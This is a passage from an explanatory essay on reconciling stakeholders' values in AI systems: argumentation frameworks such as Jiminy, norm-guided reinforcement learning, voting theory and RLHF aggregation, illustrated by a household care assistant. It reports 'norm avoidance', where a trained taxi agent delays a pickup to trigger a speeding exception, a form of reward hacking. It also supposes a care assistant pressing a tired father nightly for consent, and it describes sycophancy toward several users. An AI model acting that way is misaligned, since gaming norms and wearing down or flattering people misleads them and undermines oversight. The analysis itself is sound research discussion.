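Trevor Bench-Capon extended the theory in 2003 by attaching a value to each argument. An *audience* is a ranking of these values. An attack fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. People with the same ranking belong to the same audience, and anyone whose ranking changes moves to a different one.

Suppose argument A promotes safety, argument B promotes privacy and attacks A, and C is a fact that attacks B. In Bench-Capon's framework, every audience ranks facts above values. B's attack on A fails for an audience that puts safety first. It succeeds for an audience that puts privacy first, but C defeats B, so A survives for both audiences.

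Two more arguments concern the son. Argument D is that the assistant should message him, because he could look in on his father that evening. Argument E is that it should not, because the father spoke in confidence. They attack each other, and this time no fact defeats either.

| Argument | Value | Safety first | Privacy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: log the dose | Safety | Survives | Survives |
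| B: leave it out | Privacy | Fails | Fails |
| C: only the nurse can open the log | Fact | Survives | Survives |
| D: message the son | Safety | Survives | Fails |
| E: keep it from the son | Privacy | Fails | Survives |

Bench-Capon calls an argument *objectively acceptable* if it survives for every audience and *subjectively acceptable* if it survives for at least one. D and E are only subjectively acceptable. This distinction makes precise what it means for a conclusion to depend on a viewpoint. Whether to message the son depends on how someone ranks safety and privacy, but whether to log the dose doesn't. Someone who wants one set of norms for everyone could adopt the log rule without settling which value matters more, but would need further justification for messaging the son.

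"Objectively" is a strong word for this result, which holds only for the arguments that people have put forward so far. If the nurse often leaves her computer open in the kitchen, that fact attacks C. B then becomes acceptable again, and the decision about the log also depends on the ranking.

The result also depends on who labels the arguments. Suppose the father opposes the log because the nurse would press him to go back to tablets that make him dizzy, and he is afraid of falling. If a designer labels his argument "independence", an audience that puts safety first will overrule him. If the designer labels it "safety", his argument and A promote the same value, so no audience's ranking can decide between them.

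Checking every audience one by one soon becomes impractical as the number of values grows. Two values can be strictly ranked in two ways, five in 120, and Schwartz's ten basic values in 3,628,800.

### A smart home that detects marijuana

Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, applied these ideas to an AI system that serves several stakeholders. Their example is a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where the law forbids it. The house can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. The stakeholders are the family, the manufacturer and the legal system, and the dispute has five arguments:

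- The parents' norms imply that the house should tell them and not the police. These norms promote health, responsibility and autonomy.
- The legal norms imply that the house should call the police, which promotes health and legality.
- The manufacturer wants to do right by its customers and protect their privacy, so the house should not report them unless the law requires it.
- The teenager argues that smoking for a medical purpose isn't illegal.
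- The house has observed that the smoking is recreational.

The observation defeats the teenager's argument without appeal to values. Two preferred extensions remain, one containing the legal argument and the other containing the parents' and the manufacturer's arguments against calling the police.

To choose between the conflicting arguments, Liao and colleagues rank the values they promote, from highest to lowest, as legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, the good of consumers, and health. Under the *democratic principle*, one set of values is at least as good as another if its highest value ranks at least as high as the other's highest. The legal argument wins because it promotes legality, the top value, and the house calls the police. The *elitist principle* compares the lowest value in each set instead. Both sides appeal to health, the bottom value, so they tie.

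Only one of the three stakeholders wanted the police involved, so the method doesn't simply follow the majority. The result depends heavily on the ranking, though. If legality moved down one place, below responsibility, the democratic principle would favour the parents and the manufacturer. Liao and colleagues assume the ranking is already supplied. They use that single ranking to choose between finished sets of arguments, whereas Bench-Capon's method shows which arguments are acceptable under each possible ranking.

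### Jiminy's three stages

Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, no longer assume one ranking for all occasions, because people may not agree on one. Their adviser is a component that recommends actions to another AI system when the situation triggers at least one stakeholder's norms.

Stakeholders can't be consulted on every decision, so they supply their norms in advance. A *regulative* norm requires something, a *permissive* norm states an exception, and a *constitutive* norm states what counts as what, for example that a signature on a document can count as a contract. The adviser builds arguments by applying these norms to the facts. Arguments from permissive or constitutive norms take priority over arguments from regulative norms, and plain facts take priority over both constitutive and regulative norms. Stakeholders can state a norm without explaining the moral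 theory behind it, and others can see and criticise it.

The worked example is a smart speaker made by a company registered in Norway. The speaker collects recordings, and one of them indicates a threat that could cost many lives. The law, the user and the manufacturer have each supplied two norms:

- Law: the manufacturer's device should comply with the law, and a company doing business legally in Norway must comply with the GDPR, the European data protection regulation.
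- User: a device that collects data should protect its users' privacy, and a device that learns of a grave danger to society should report it.
- Manufacturer: a device that detects such a danger should collect data without explicit permission, and registration in Norway counts as doing business legally there.

Taken separately, the law's norms support legal compliance and the manufacturer's support collecting the data. The user's two norms conflict, and privacy prevails because the researchers let privacy defeat reporting but not the reverse. The three results all contradict one another, so the adviser uses up to three stages to resolve them.

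1. It compares the stakeholders' arguments by putting them all into one framework. Two outcomes survive: either collect the data and report the threat, or protect privacy. The general demand to comply with the law is in neither outcome, because other arguments defeat it.
2. It pools the norms, so that an argument can combine norms from different stakeholders. The manufacturer's norm establishes that the company does business legally in Norway, and the law's norm then requires it to follow the GDPR. Neither stakeholder could have built this argument alone. But pooling leaves three possible outcomes instead of two, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that it makes this dilemma worse.
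3. It ranks the stakeholders by rules that depend on the facts. The law outranks the manufacturer if the device collects user data. The law outranks the user if there is a grave threat, and the user outranks the law if there is none. The speaker therefore complies with the law, follows the GDPR and reports the threat, at the expense of the user's privacy.

Pooling the stakeholders' norms can also resolve a dilemma. In a variant of the example, the law's norms do not require compliance with the GDPR, and they permit a company that does business legally not to protect privacy. The manufacturer's norm about registration triggers this permission, which defeats the user's demand for privacy. The speaker then complies with the law and reports the threat, without anyone having to rank the stakeholders. In the household, the nurse might require a log entry for every change to the care plan, while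 the maker's norms count a skipped reminder as a change to the plan. Together, these norms would give the assistant a reason to log the missed dose, which neither does alone.

If the recordings contained no threat, the same ranking rules would put the user above the law, and the speaker would protect privacy and still follow the GDPR. The ranking depends on the facts, not on who is talking to the speaker, so Jiminy's recommendations are not perspective-dependent.

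Liao and colleagues also try to prevent stakeholders from ranking themselves first. Suppose the rules give the manufacturer priority in emergencies, and the manufacturer's norms count every raised voice as an emergency. The manufacturer would benefit from that priority only if its classification withstood the other stakeholders' objections.

Formal argument also lets people trace a recommendation back to its reasons. A father who lost a dispute over the log could learn which argument defeated his and challenge the norm or fact behind it. With a vote, he would learn only how many people were against him.

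### Training an agent with the arguments

Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), raises several objections to Jiminy. The critique is friendly, since Leendert van der Torre, one of Jiminy's designers, supervised the thesis.

His main objection concerns privacy. Jiminy stores a model of each stakeholder's norms inside the device, where someone could read or alter it. A manufacturer might not want to reveal how its product works or what agreements it has made with others. Stakeholders also have to disclose all their arguments at once, and because opponents can use these against them, they may disclose as little as possible. The problem is worse in a family, where a model of the father's norms would include what he wants to hide from his son and why, in a device that his son pays for.

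The other objections are practical. Jiminy needs extensive hand-written rules, and its reasoning uses computing power while the device is running. Because it approves or rejects actions before they happen and can't learn from their effects, it may also forbid a small violation now that would prevent a worse one later.

Alcaraz moves the arguing into the training of a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. After each action, the system takes each norm the agent failed to follow and uses arguments from the stakeholders' models to decide whether the situation justified an exception. For example, a self-driving taxi stops on the road, which is normally forbidden. The taxi company argues that taxis may stop to pick up passengers, and the police argue that this exception doesn't apply when there is a parking space nearby. The system computes the grounded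 extension, and if the norm is in it, the agent receives a violation signal of −1. If two arguments attack each other and neither prevails, a fixed ranking of the stakeholders breaks the tie.

The agent learns two estimates for each action, one of future reward and one of future violations. It first keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations, then takes the most rewarding of these. In Alcaraz's illustration, stopping on the road has an expected reward of 100 and driving at 70 km/h has 80, but each involves one violation. Driving at 50 km/h gives 60 and driving at 30 km/h gives 40, both without a violation. The agent therefore drives at 50 km/h to the parking space. Because violations and reward stay separate, no reward can outweigh a violation, so the designer doesn't need to set a penalty that exceeds every possible reward.

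Once training ends, the designers can remove the stakeholder models, and investigators can reconnect them if the agent causes harm. This answers much of the privacy objection, though anyone who handles the models during training can still see them. But without the models, the deployed agent has no arguments to show a user who asks why it did something. The father would have to wait for an investigation to get the explanation that Jiminy could give him at once.

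Alcaraz also changes how the system handles conflicts between norms. The arguments settle whether each norm applies, but when the agent can't satisfy two norms that both apply, the basic version treats them as equally important and minimises the number of violations. Because it counts norms rather than people, one serious breach of confidence would count the same as one late log entry. He suggests adding weights or an order of priority, which somebody would have to supply.

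### What the taxi experiments found

Alcaraz tested the system on a simulated taxi in a ten-by-ten grid, with two stakeholders and three norms against driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. Training the agent for two million steps took about ten minutes on an ordinary processor.

In the basic version of the task, the agent learned a route with no violations and a reward of 77 out of a possible 79. In a second version, waiting carried no penalty until the passenger was on board, and the agent reached the maximum reward of 140.5, again with no violations. A third version overrode the exceptions to the speed limit in one case out of ten, as a human operator might, and the agent still complied.

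He also tried a more tolerant rule for choosing actions, which accepts slightly more expected violations in return for more reward. With a tolerance of one violation, the agent drove across the pavement to shorten its route. A designer who sets the tolerance therefore decides how much lawbreaking to accept for a faster trip.

These results show that the parts work together and that an agent can learn norms with exceptions. They do not show that the exceptions reached by argument were good, since the researcher wrote both the arguments and the environment. The experiments also compare the two ways of choosing actions only with each other, so they don't measure how much the arguing adds over a plain list of exceptions.

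### Agents that bring about their own exceptions

The agent reached the maximum score in the second version with an unexpected strategy. The taxi company's norms treat a taxi as late if it has a passenger on board in the evening, and a late taxi may exceed the speed limit. Driving fast carried half the penalty per step of driving slowly. Since waiting no longer carried a penalty, the agent put off picking up the passenger until evening and then drove fast.

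Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance* and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score without doing what its designers intended. The agent had arranged for the exception to apply, so it didn't break the speed limit.

A care assistant could do the same. Suppose it is allowed to tell a son about his father's missed dose only if the father agrees, and its training rewards it for keeping relatives informed. It could ask the father every night, when he is tired, until he says yes, and no violation would appear in its record.

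Alcaraz thinks it is implausible that designers could solve this just by writing better norms, because conceptual flaws have gone unnoticed many times in the history of computer science. There is also a difficulty in principle, because meeting the condition of an exception isn't always a trick. For example, a driver may move to a taxi rank because stopping is allowed there. Whether it is a trick depends on the exception's purpose. The speeding exception exists to help passengers who are running late, and this agent made its passenger late. A framework that contains only the current facts can't distinguish that taxi from one held up by traffic.

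Someone could add an argument that the exception doesn't apply if the agent caused the delay, which would attack the exception and restore the speed limit. The system would then need a record of how the delay arose, and the person writing the arguments would have to foresee that an agent might cause a delay to escape the limit. Alcaraz offers a preliminary definition of norm avoidance and a partial remedy for it in reinforcement learning. His small test environments vary whether the agent or an outside event lifts the norm, and whether there is a fully compliant route to the goal.

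### Who writes the norms and the rankings

The stakeholders write Jiminy's norms with an engineer's help and must foresee the situations the norms will cover. The engineer can revise the norms later, but only after someone notices a gap.

The framework's designers also make choices that apply to every stakeholder, including which demands contradict each other. In the speaker example, the researchers stipulated that complying with the law contradicts protecting privacy, so the user loses even though following the GDPR is compatible with privacy in the same framework. Many lawyers would reject that stipulation, but a user who supplied only norms couldn't change it.

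The ranking rules matter most, although Liao and colleagues treat them as a last resort. The researchers assume the rules are given and say that their source depends on the domain. Reasons alone did not settle the 2023 speaker example or the 2019 marijuana example, and in both the researchers supplied the ranking that did. Formal argument therefore does not remove the need to decide whose norms come first, but it does narrow the decision, because people can debate a rule such as "a grave threat puts the law above the user" before anyone knows whom it will hurt.

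Norms can also leave out good solutions. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) lists three ways to resolve a moral conflict, taken from the philosopher Daniel Statman. *Integration* finds an option that satisfies every demand well enough, *compromise* partly satisfies each, and *compensation* sets one claim aside but makes up for the loss. Jiminy chooses only among actions that appear in somebody's norms. If the father's norm is to leave the dose out and the nurse's is to record it, the adviser can't propose a log that shows a gap. Someone in the household would have to think of that option and add it.

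Language models might supply missing arguments and options, but *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) cites a finding by Flechtner that simulations with these models still fail to meet standards of deliberation and representation on contested ethical questions. It also cites the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's distinction between justifying a norm by reasoning alone and justifying it in argument with the people it affects, who can contest it. Habermas favoured the second. Jiminy falls between the two, since real stakeholders write the norms but the arguments come from their stored models, so the father can't hear the nurse's reason and change his mind.

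Alcaraz proposes an algorithm that learns the exceptions to a norm from data on how people behave. This would save a great deal of writing exceptions by hand, but someone must still identify the norm first. The algorithm would also learn whatever exceptions people make, including unfair ones.

### Whether the approach works beyond small examples

*Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) observes that most systems built from AI agents have no explicit mechanism for resolving conflicts, and recommends using argumentation to resolve them. There is little evidence that this would work at scale. The 2023 paper on Jiminy reports no experiments, and the taxi experiments used a hundred squares and three norms.

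Computing time is a problem for some versions of the method. Each of Jiminy's stages adds arguments or attacks, and Liao and colleagues warn that the number of candidate outcomes grows exponentially. They suggest that a self-driving car run the stages until a deadline and use the latest recommendation. For sensitive decisions, they suggest stopping at the earliest stage that resolves the dilemma, so that the system ranks stakeholders only when necessary.

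Grounded extensions are much faster to compute. Alcaraz reports that computing one for a framework with 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks took about six milliseconds. But when two arguments attack each other and no other argument resolves the conflict, the grounded extension includes neither, so this method often gives no recommendation in the cases where people most need one.

Writing the arguments is probably the harder problem. Somebody would have to compose the 2,000 arguments, decide which attack which, and update them as the father's health and his relations with his son change. A maker could do this once for a few common disputes, such as missed doses, and ask each household to correct the result. The assistant would have no norms to argue from in disputes that nobody had anticipated.

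The father and the nurse may rank the norms differently even with a complete set of arguments. They might agree that the nurse's norms come first when there is a danger to life, but disagree about whose come first on an ordinary evening. If neither has a reason that the other must accept, the AI's maker has to choose a ranking itself or combine theirs by voting or weighting.

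## Combining viewpoints by votes and weights

If a developer can't settle by argument whose norms come first, it can ask everyone for a ranking or a score and calculate a rule from the answers. Everyone's view then counts for something, and a quarrel that might last for weeks ends at once. But the tally doesn't record whether members of the household feared a wrong prescription or wanted to spite the father. *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) compares calculation with group discussion. Calculation is quick and always gives the same result for the same answers, but it may impose an outcome that nobody chose. Discussion encourages voluntary compromise, but it is slow, and dominant speakers or pressure for unanimity can distort it.

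The result also depends on the formula. People who agree on every input can reach opposite rules by combining the inputs differently.

### A vote that goes round in a circle

Suppose the father, the nurse and the son vote on the three rules from the contractualist test: *silence* (leave the dose out if the father asks), *log* (record it for the nurse, and tell the son only if his father agrees) and *disclosure* (tell both the nurse and the son).

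| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Father | Silence | Log | Disclosure |
| Nurse | Log | Disclosure | Silence |
| Son | Disclosure | Silence | Log |

The son's ranking is unusual but understandable. He wants to know, but if he can't, he would rather the nurse didn't know either, because he fears she will recommend a care home.

The father and the son prefer silence to the log, the father and the nurse prefer the log to disclosure, and the nurse and the son prefer disclosure to silence, so every rule loses to another by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. If three people ranked three options at random, a cycle would occur in one of every 18 votes on average.

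The maker could hold two votes, the first between two of the rules and the second between the winner and the third rule. If the first vote is between silence and the log, silence wins and then loses to disclosure. If it is between the log and disclosure, the log wins and then loses to silence. If it is between disclosure and silence, disclosure wins and then loses to the log. The maker can therefore get any of the three rules by choosing the order of the votes.

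The cycle disappears if the son ranks the log second, because the log then beats each of the other rules by two to one. The three rules can be placed on a line from least to most revealing. When an odd number of voters judge options along the same line, and each likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, the middle voter's favourite beats every other option in a majority vote. Many household disputes probably meet these conditions.

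### Arrow's theorem and what scores change

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that replacing majority voting with a cleverer method would not remove the difficulty. He looked for a method that would turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking without cycles. He set three conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
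- No single person's ranking always prevails.

No method satisfies all three. An assistant that always adopted the son's ranking would meet the first two and fail the third.

The theorem shows that every method fails for at least some possible rankings. Those rankings may never arise in a particular household, so votes may still be useful. The theorem applies only to methods that use rankings. Scores contain more information because they show how strongly people feel.

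Suppose the father scores silence 1, the log 0.6 and disclosure 0. The nurse scores them 0, 1 and 0.4, and the son scores them 0.2, 0 and 1. The rankings are the same as before, but the totals are 1.2 for silence, 1.6 for the log and 1.4 for disclosure, so the log wins. Adding scores satisfies versions of Arrow's three conditions restated for scores.

This works only if a 0.6 from the father means the same as a 0.6 from the nurse. If the son doubles all his numbers, his preferences are unchanged, but disclosure now beats the log 2.4 to 1.6. Amartya Sen showed that knowing how strongly each person feels doesn't avoid Arrow's result unless we can also compare one person's feelings with another's. Abia and colleagues suggest that research on combining values can build on this work.

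A maker might rescale everyone's scores to make them comparable, giving each person's worst option 0 and their best 1. This brings back a problem that Arrow's second condition excludes. Suppose the maker adds a fourth rule, under which the assistant announces each missed dose to the whole extended family. For the father, going from disclosure to this rule is as bad as going from silence to disclosure. On his new scale, disclosure rises from 0 to 0.5 and the log from 0.6 to 0.8. If the others' scores stay the same, disclosure now beats the log by 1.9 to 1.8, so adding a rule that nobody would choose has changed the winner.

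### Averaging with a parameter

The maker could also combine people's values and work out the rule from the result. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, proposed a family of methods controlled by one number, *p*. If person *i* gives a value the weight *aᵢ* and has influence *wᵢ*, the compromise is the number *x* that makes this sum as small as possible:

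Σ *wᵢ* |*aᵢ* − *x*|ᵖ

Each term is the gap between one person's view and the compromise, raised to the power *p*. A larger *p* makes large gaps count for more.

Suppose the nurse, the son and the maker each give safety a weight of 0.9 against privacy. The neighbour with the spare key gives it 0.2 and the father 0.1. All five have equal influence.

| *p* | Compromise | Sum of the five gaps | Largest gap |
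|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.80 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 1.84 | 0.46 |
| Without limit | 0.50 | 1.90 | 0.40 |

At *p* = 1 the compromise is the median. Moving it slightly below 0.9 would bring it closer to two people and further from three, so it stays at 0.9, the same result as if the father and the neighbour had not taken part. At *p* = 2 the compromise is the mean. As *p* grows without limit, only the largest gap matters, and the compromise approaches the midpoint between the two extremes. Safety then gets no more weight than privacy, although three of the five people put safety far ahead.

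Lera-Leri and colleagues call *p* = 1 utilitarian, because it minimises total disagreement, and *p* = ∞ egalitarian, because it minimises the disagreement of the person furthest from the compromise. The egalitarian label can mislead, since the person with the most unusual opinion isn't always the worst off. The father is frail and has the lowest weight for safety, so here a high *p* protects someone vulnerable, but it would equally protect a rich relative with eccentric views. Abia and colleagues recommend a high *p* when a minority needs something that others overlook, such as ramps in place of stairs, and suggest *p* = 1 if some participants only want to wreck the process. The formula can't distinguish these two kinds of outlier, so the person who sets *p* has to judge which kind is present.

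Influence weights have less effect than they seem to. If the maker counts the father's answer three times, the compromise falls from 0.9 to 0.2 at *p* = 1 and from 0.6 to about 0.46 at *p* = 2. At the egalitarian end it stays at 0.5, because the weights no longer affect the result. A maker who wanted to give the father extra say over his own medicine could not do it with weights at that setting.

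### What the parameter does to real data

In *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024) applied the method to 795 residents of a Dutch municipality who took part in a consultation on energy policy. Researchers had estimated how each resident ranked five values from their choices and comments. Cost-effectiveness tied with nature and landscape for first place at *p* = 1 and came first alone from *p* = 2 to *p* = 10. At the egalitarian end, all five values tied because the midpoint between the highest and lowest ranks anyone gave was the same for each value.

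The researchers also combined residents' yes-or-no judgments about which values were relevant to each policy. No majority considered any value relevant to any policy, so *p* = 1 gave "no" in every case, while the egalitarian setting always gave one half. An official who chose either extreme on principle would therefore have seen no differences between values or policies. Only the mean showed these differences, for example that 45% of residents considered leadership relevant to a policy of letting the municipality take charge.

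In a second test, the method combined survey data from 34 European countries. The researchers labelled each country's share of people who find religion important as its preference for "religiosity", and the rest as its preference for "permissiveness". With countries weighted by population, the compromise gave religiosity 0.44 at *p* = 1, 0.495 at *p* = 2, 0.52 at *p* = 3 and 0.58 at the egalitarian end. The preferred value therefore switched from permissiveness to religiosity between *p* = 2 and *p* = 3, although the survey data were the same. The egalitarian figure is the midpoint between Georgia, at 0.94, and Czechia, at 0.22, so the other 32 countries had no effect on it.

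The same *p* can also have different effects on different data. Lera-Leri and colleagues found that the compromise becomes closer to the egalitarian answer than to the utilitarian one at a *p* near 3 for the Dutch data and between 2 and 3 for the European data. They advise decision-makers to plot the compromise's distance from each answer before choosing *p*. This is sensible advice, but it also lets decision-makers choose *p* to get the result they want.

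### Exaggeration and other ways to add up

People may also misreport their views to pull the compromise towards them. If the father claims to give safety 0 instead of his real 0.1, the mean falls from 0.60 to 0.58 and the egalitarian compromise from 0.50 to 0.45. The median doesn't move, which makes it the hardest setting to manipulate in the household, but it also ignores the father's view. *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (2018) proves a related result for a family of methods that combine scientific reviewers' opinions and have two parameters like *p*. Setting both to 1 gives the only method in the family that satisfies two conditions on respecting reviewers' shared opinions and also gives no reviewer a reason to lie.

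Other methods score each option for each person and combine those scores, without first looking for a compromise between values. *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (2025) uses a single parameter that ranges from the plain average to the score of the worst-off person. In between, worse-off people receive more weight. This protects whoever does badly under a rule, whatever their opinions, as egalitarians usually want.

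Another method is to multiply people's gains, as Levine and colleagues do to approximate a bargain. For two people, gains of 9 and 1 have a higher sum than gains of 4 each, but a lower product. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) asked people to choose the best compromise in such cases, and they strongly preferred the options with the highest product. The study also tested GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Even when adding and multiplying favoured the same option, GPT-4 chose it less often than people did. An assistant asked to find a fair compromise in its own way may therefore use a standard that the household doesn't share.

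### Why the order of the steps matters

A method has to combine scores across several people and several values, and it can do either first. Suppose the nurse scores a rule 1 for safety and 0 for privacy, and the father does the reverse. A cautious maker judges a rule by the value on which it scores lowest.

If the maker takes each person's lowest score first, it gets 0 for both the nurse and the father, so the average is 0. If it averages the two people's scores first, the rule gets 0.5 for both safety and privacy, so the lowest score is 0.5. The rule therefore looks either unacceptable or middling, depending on the order of the steps. Averaging people first hides that each of them sees a complete failure on one value. Averaging first would be reasonable if the two were making rough estimates of the same fact, because their errors might cancel out, but it is much harder to defend if they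 mean different things by safety.

Merging people's weights and their scores separately can go further wrong. Suppose the nurse gives safety a weight of 0.9 and privacy 0.1, and the father does the reverse. By her weights and scores, the rule gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. By his, it gets 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The merged weights and merged scores are all 0.5, so the rule scores only 0.5 in the merged value system, even though both people rate it highly.

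If all the scores are reversed, each person rates the new rule at 0.1, but the merged system still gives 0.5. It can't distinguish a rule that both people rate highly from one that both rate poorly, so it fails the weakest of Arrow's conditions. Lera-Leri and colleagues combine interpretations and preferences in two separate steps, which at *p* = 2 amounts to taking these averages.

Abia and colleagues trace this failure to people interpreting the same value differently. If two people put security first, but one means widespread gun ownership and the other strict gun control, the merged system puts security first under an interpretation that neither holds. Abia and colleagues suggest splitting such a value in two, or leaving it out when interpretations differ too much. Their main proposal is *minimal decision divergence*, which chooses the merged system whose ranking of actions is closest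 to the rankings that people's own systems produce. That would avoid the failure, since the nurse and the father agree about which rule is better. But they describe it as a principle rather than a working system. Because the calculation grows with the number of possible actions, it is easiest to apply to a short list of rules like the household's.

### Training a language model as a hidden vote

Developers of language models also combine viewpoints, often without deciding how. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer turns raters' comparisons into a *reward*, a score for each answer. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability

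e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

where r is the reward. If 60% of raters choose A, its reward ends up about 0.41 higher. The number would be the same if every rater wavered between the two answers or if two camps held firm and opposite views.

In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed that fitting one reward to raters who differ in ways the data don't record amounts to using a voting rule called the *Borda count*. An answer's Borda score is the number of comparisons it wins against all the alternatives. Suppose 100 raters compare three answers to the question of who should hear about a missed dose:

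- A: nobody
- B: the nurse
- C: the nurse and the son

Sixty raters prefer answer A to B and B to C, and forty prefer B to C and C to A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, but B beats C by 100 to 0, so B wins 140 comparisons in total, against 120 for A and 40 for C. The trained reward is therefore highest for B, but it would have been highest for A if the developer had left out C. B may well be the better compromise, since every rater puts it first or second. Still, the developer's choice of which answers to compare determined the result, and nobody presented that choice as a decision about values.

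Ge, Halpern and colleagues tested this kind of training against conditions from voting theory in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024). One condition is that if majorities rank all the answers without a cycle, the reward should rank them in the same way. The example above violates it. Another is Arrow's first condition, that the reward should respect unanimous preferences. Ge and colleagues showed that training can violate this one too when the reward must be a weighted sum of an answer's features, because such a formula may not be flexible enough to fit everyone's choices. They also constructed rules that satisfy both conditions. Their analysis assumes much more complete information about each rater's preferences than companies usually collect, so it is better at showing which faults are possible than at predicting how often they occur.

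Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues proposed an alternative in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024). Their method groups raters with similar preferences, fits a reward for each group, and trains the model to maximise the lowest group's reward. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 with 80% of raters and 0.1 with the rest, while a second scores 0.6 and 0.5. Averaging favours the first answer by 0.74 to 0.58, whereas maximising the lowest reward favours the second. The paper reported that the method won comparisons more than 16% more often on average than ordinary training, and more than 33% more often for minority groups, with no loss to the majority.

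The method shares some weaknesses with the egalitarian end of Lera-Leri's scale. A group that gives every answer a low score always counts as the worst off and so determines the result, even if nothing could satisfy it. The rewards of different groups must also be comparable, which pairwise choices alone can't establish. And the method doesn't protect individuals whose views are unusual within their group.

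### Later work with several rewards or agreements

Later researchers have increasingly questioned the assumption of a single reward. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single reward can reproduce majority preferences only if they contain no cycle. In the paper's statistical model, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of possible answers grows. Real opinions are less random than this model assumes, but a language model can give an enormous number of answers, so cycles may still occur.

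In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025) propose a collection of reward functions. For any two answers, the share of reward functions that favour the first should match the share of raters who do. If raters split 60–40, six of ten reward functions would favour one answer and four the other. This preserves the disagreement without requiring developers to know which group each rater belongs to. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) instead preserve disagreement by learning separate value weights for each group.

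Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, revise the *p* method. Each person states their values and how far they are willing to move from them. A program links two people if each one's value system is within the other's tolerance, gradually moves linked value systems closer together, and cuts a link if they drift too far apart. Each remaining cluster gets its own agreement.

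They tested the method on 876 participants in the same Dutch consultation. To set the tolerance, they measured the distance between every pair of participants.

| Tolerance | Number of agreements | Average distance between members' value weights |
|---|---|---|
| Largest distance between any pair | 1 | 0.25 |
| Wide enough for three-quarters of pairs | 3 | 0.12 |
| Wide enough for half of pairs | 8 | 0.08 |

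When the tolerance covered only a quarter of pairs, there were 45 groups, with one large main group and mostly very small others, many of them a single person. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues prefer the version with eight groups. One of these groups ranked becoming the country's sustainable energy supplier first among the six policies and another ranked it last, a disagreement that a single compromise would have hidden. In data from 36 European countries, a tolerance that covered half of pairs produced two groups, one more religious and mostly eastern, the other more permissive and mostly western.

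Members were generally closer to their group's agreement than to the single compromises that the older method produced, partly because a smaller group has less to reconcile. The formula also gives more influence to people who weight a value heavily. It divides each person's gap by 1 minus the weight they give the value, then squares the result. Someone who claims a weight of 0.9 for safety therefore pulls the shared interpretation of safety 25 times as hard as someone who claims 0.5, which gives people a reason to exaggerate. The experiments used survey data, not language models, so they don't show how well a chatbot would serve the groups.

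Having several agreements works for a municipality that can adopt different energy policies in different districts. It is less useful in the case of the missed tablets. With a moderate tolerance, the nurse, the son and the maker would form one group and the father and the neighbour another, but there is only one log, which either records the missed dose or doesn't.

### Norms and values that change together

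All these methods use people's answers from one moment. After six months with the log, the father may no longer mind it, or he may have stopped talking to the assistant. Ajmeri and colleagues argue that a group and its AI agents should therefore aim for *value-norm equilibrium*, in which the norms in force and the members' values support each other. They expect this equilibrium to be temporary, because people join and leave, their priorities shift, and new technology or laws change the norms.

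Two processes would bring the group back towards equilibrium. In *norm revision*, the organisation changes a rule that fits its members' values badly. In *value reflection*, members reconsider their priorities, or notice priorities they had never put into words. Ajmeri and colleagues think that norm revision isn't enough on its own. If members never reflect, the organisation may have to keep rewriting its rules to suit passing moods, or respond to lasting conflicts with increasingly rigid or complex rules.

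The system first needs to measure the mismatch. A single request to omit a dose from the log may mean nothing, but a weekly request suggests the rule is wrong for this household. Ajmeri and colleagues would combine such signals with people's sense of fairness and the burden they feel, and track the results for individuals, groups and the whole organisation over time. Counting how often people comply is not enough, because a father who is afraid to object produces the same record as one who accepts the log. Ajmeri and colleagues also suggest letting people test a norm's limits through small, low-risk departures that they can justify. The father might be allowed to withhold one entry a month and say why.

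Ajmeri and colleagues describe two tipping points. At the first, people's values have changed enough that the norm has to change too. At the second, living under a norm has permanently changed people's values. How fast norms change also matters. A log rule that changed every few days would be useless to the nurse, but one that never changed might outlast the treatment it was written for. They propose using methods from control theory, the branch of engineering that keeps machines such as thermostats stable, to find a safe rate of change.

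The proposal is a research agenda of six open problems, with no system or experiment to support it. Nobody has yet estimated a tipping point of this kind or shown that the proposed measures can distinguish acceptance from fear. When members' values differ, the agenda proposes choosing between possible revisions by argumentation and voting methods, so the household's cycle could recur at every review.

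Equilibrium is also a weak test of whether a rule is good. A household where the father has given up on privacy may be as stable as one where he has come to trust the nurse. Ajmeri and colleagues accept that some disobedience can be healthy, and they want reflection to preserve people's autonomy. But an assistant rewarded for reducing mismatch could wear down the father's objections instead of changing the rule.

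## Whether adapting to a viewpoint becomes flattery or inconsistency

An assistant can also hide a disagreement by telling each person that they are right. It tells the father that his tablets are his own business, the son that families shouldn't hide such things, and the nurse that a log with gaps is useless. All three are satisfied until they compare what they were told. Researchers call this tendency to tell users what they want to hear *sycophancy*. It is a serious practical objection to letting an AI's norms vary with the user's viewpoint, because nobody who sees only one conversation can distinguish a sycophantic system from one that is applying the user's norms as its maker intended.

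### A test with two questions

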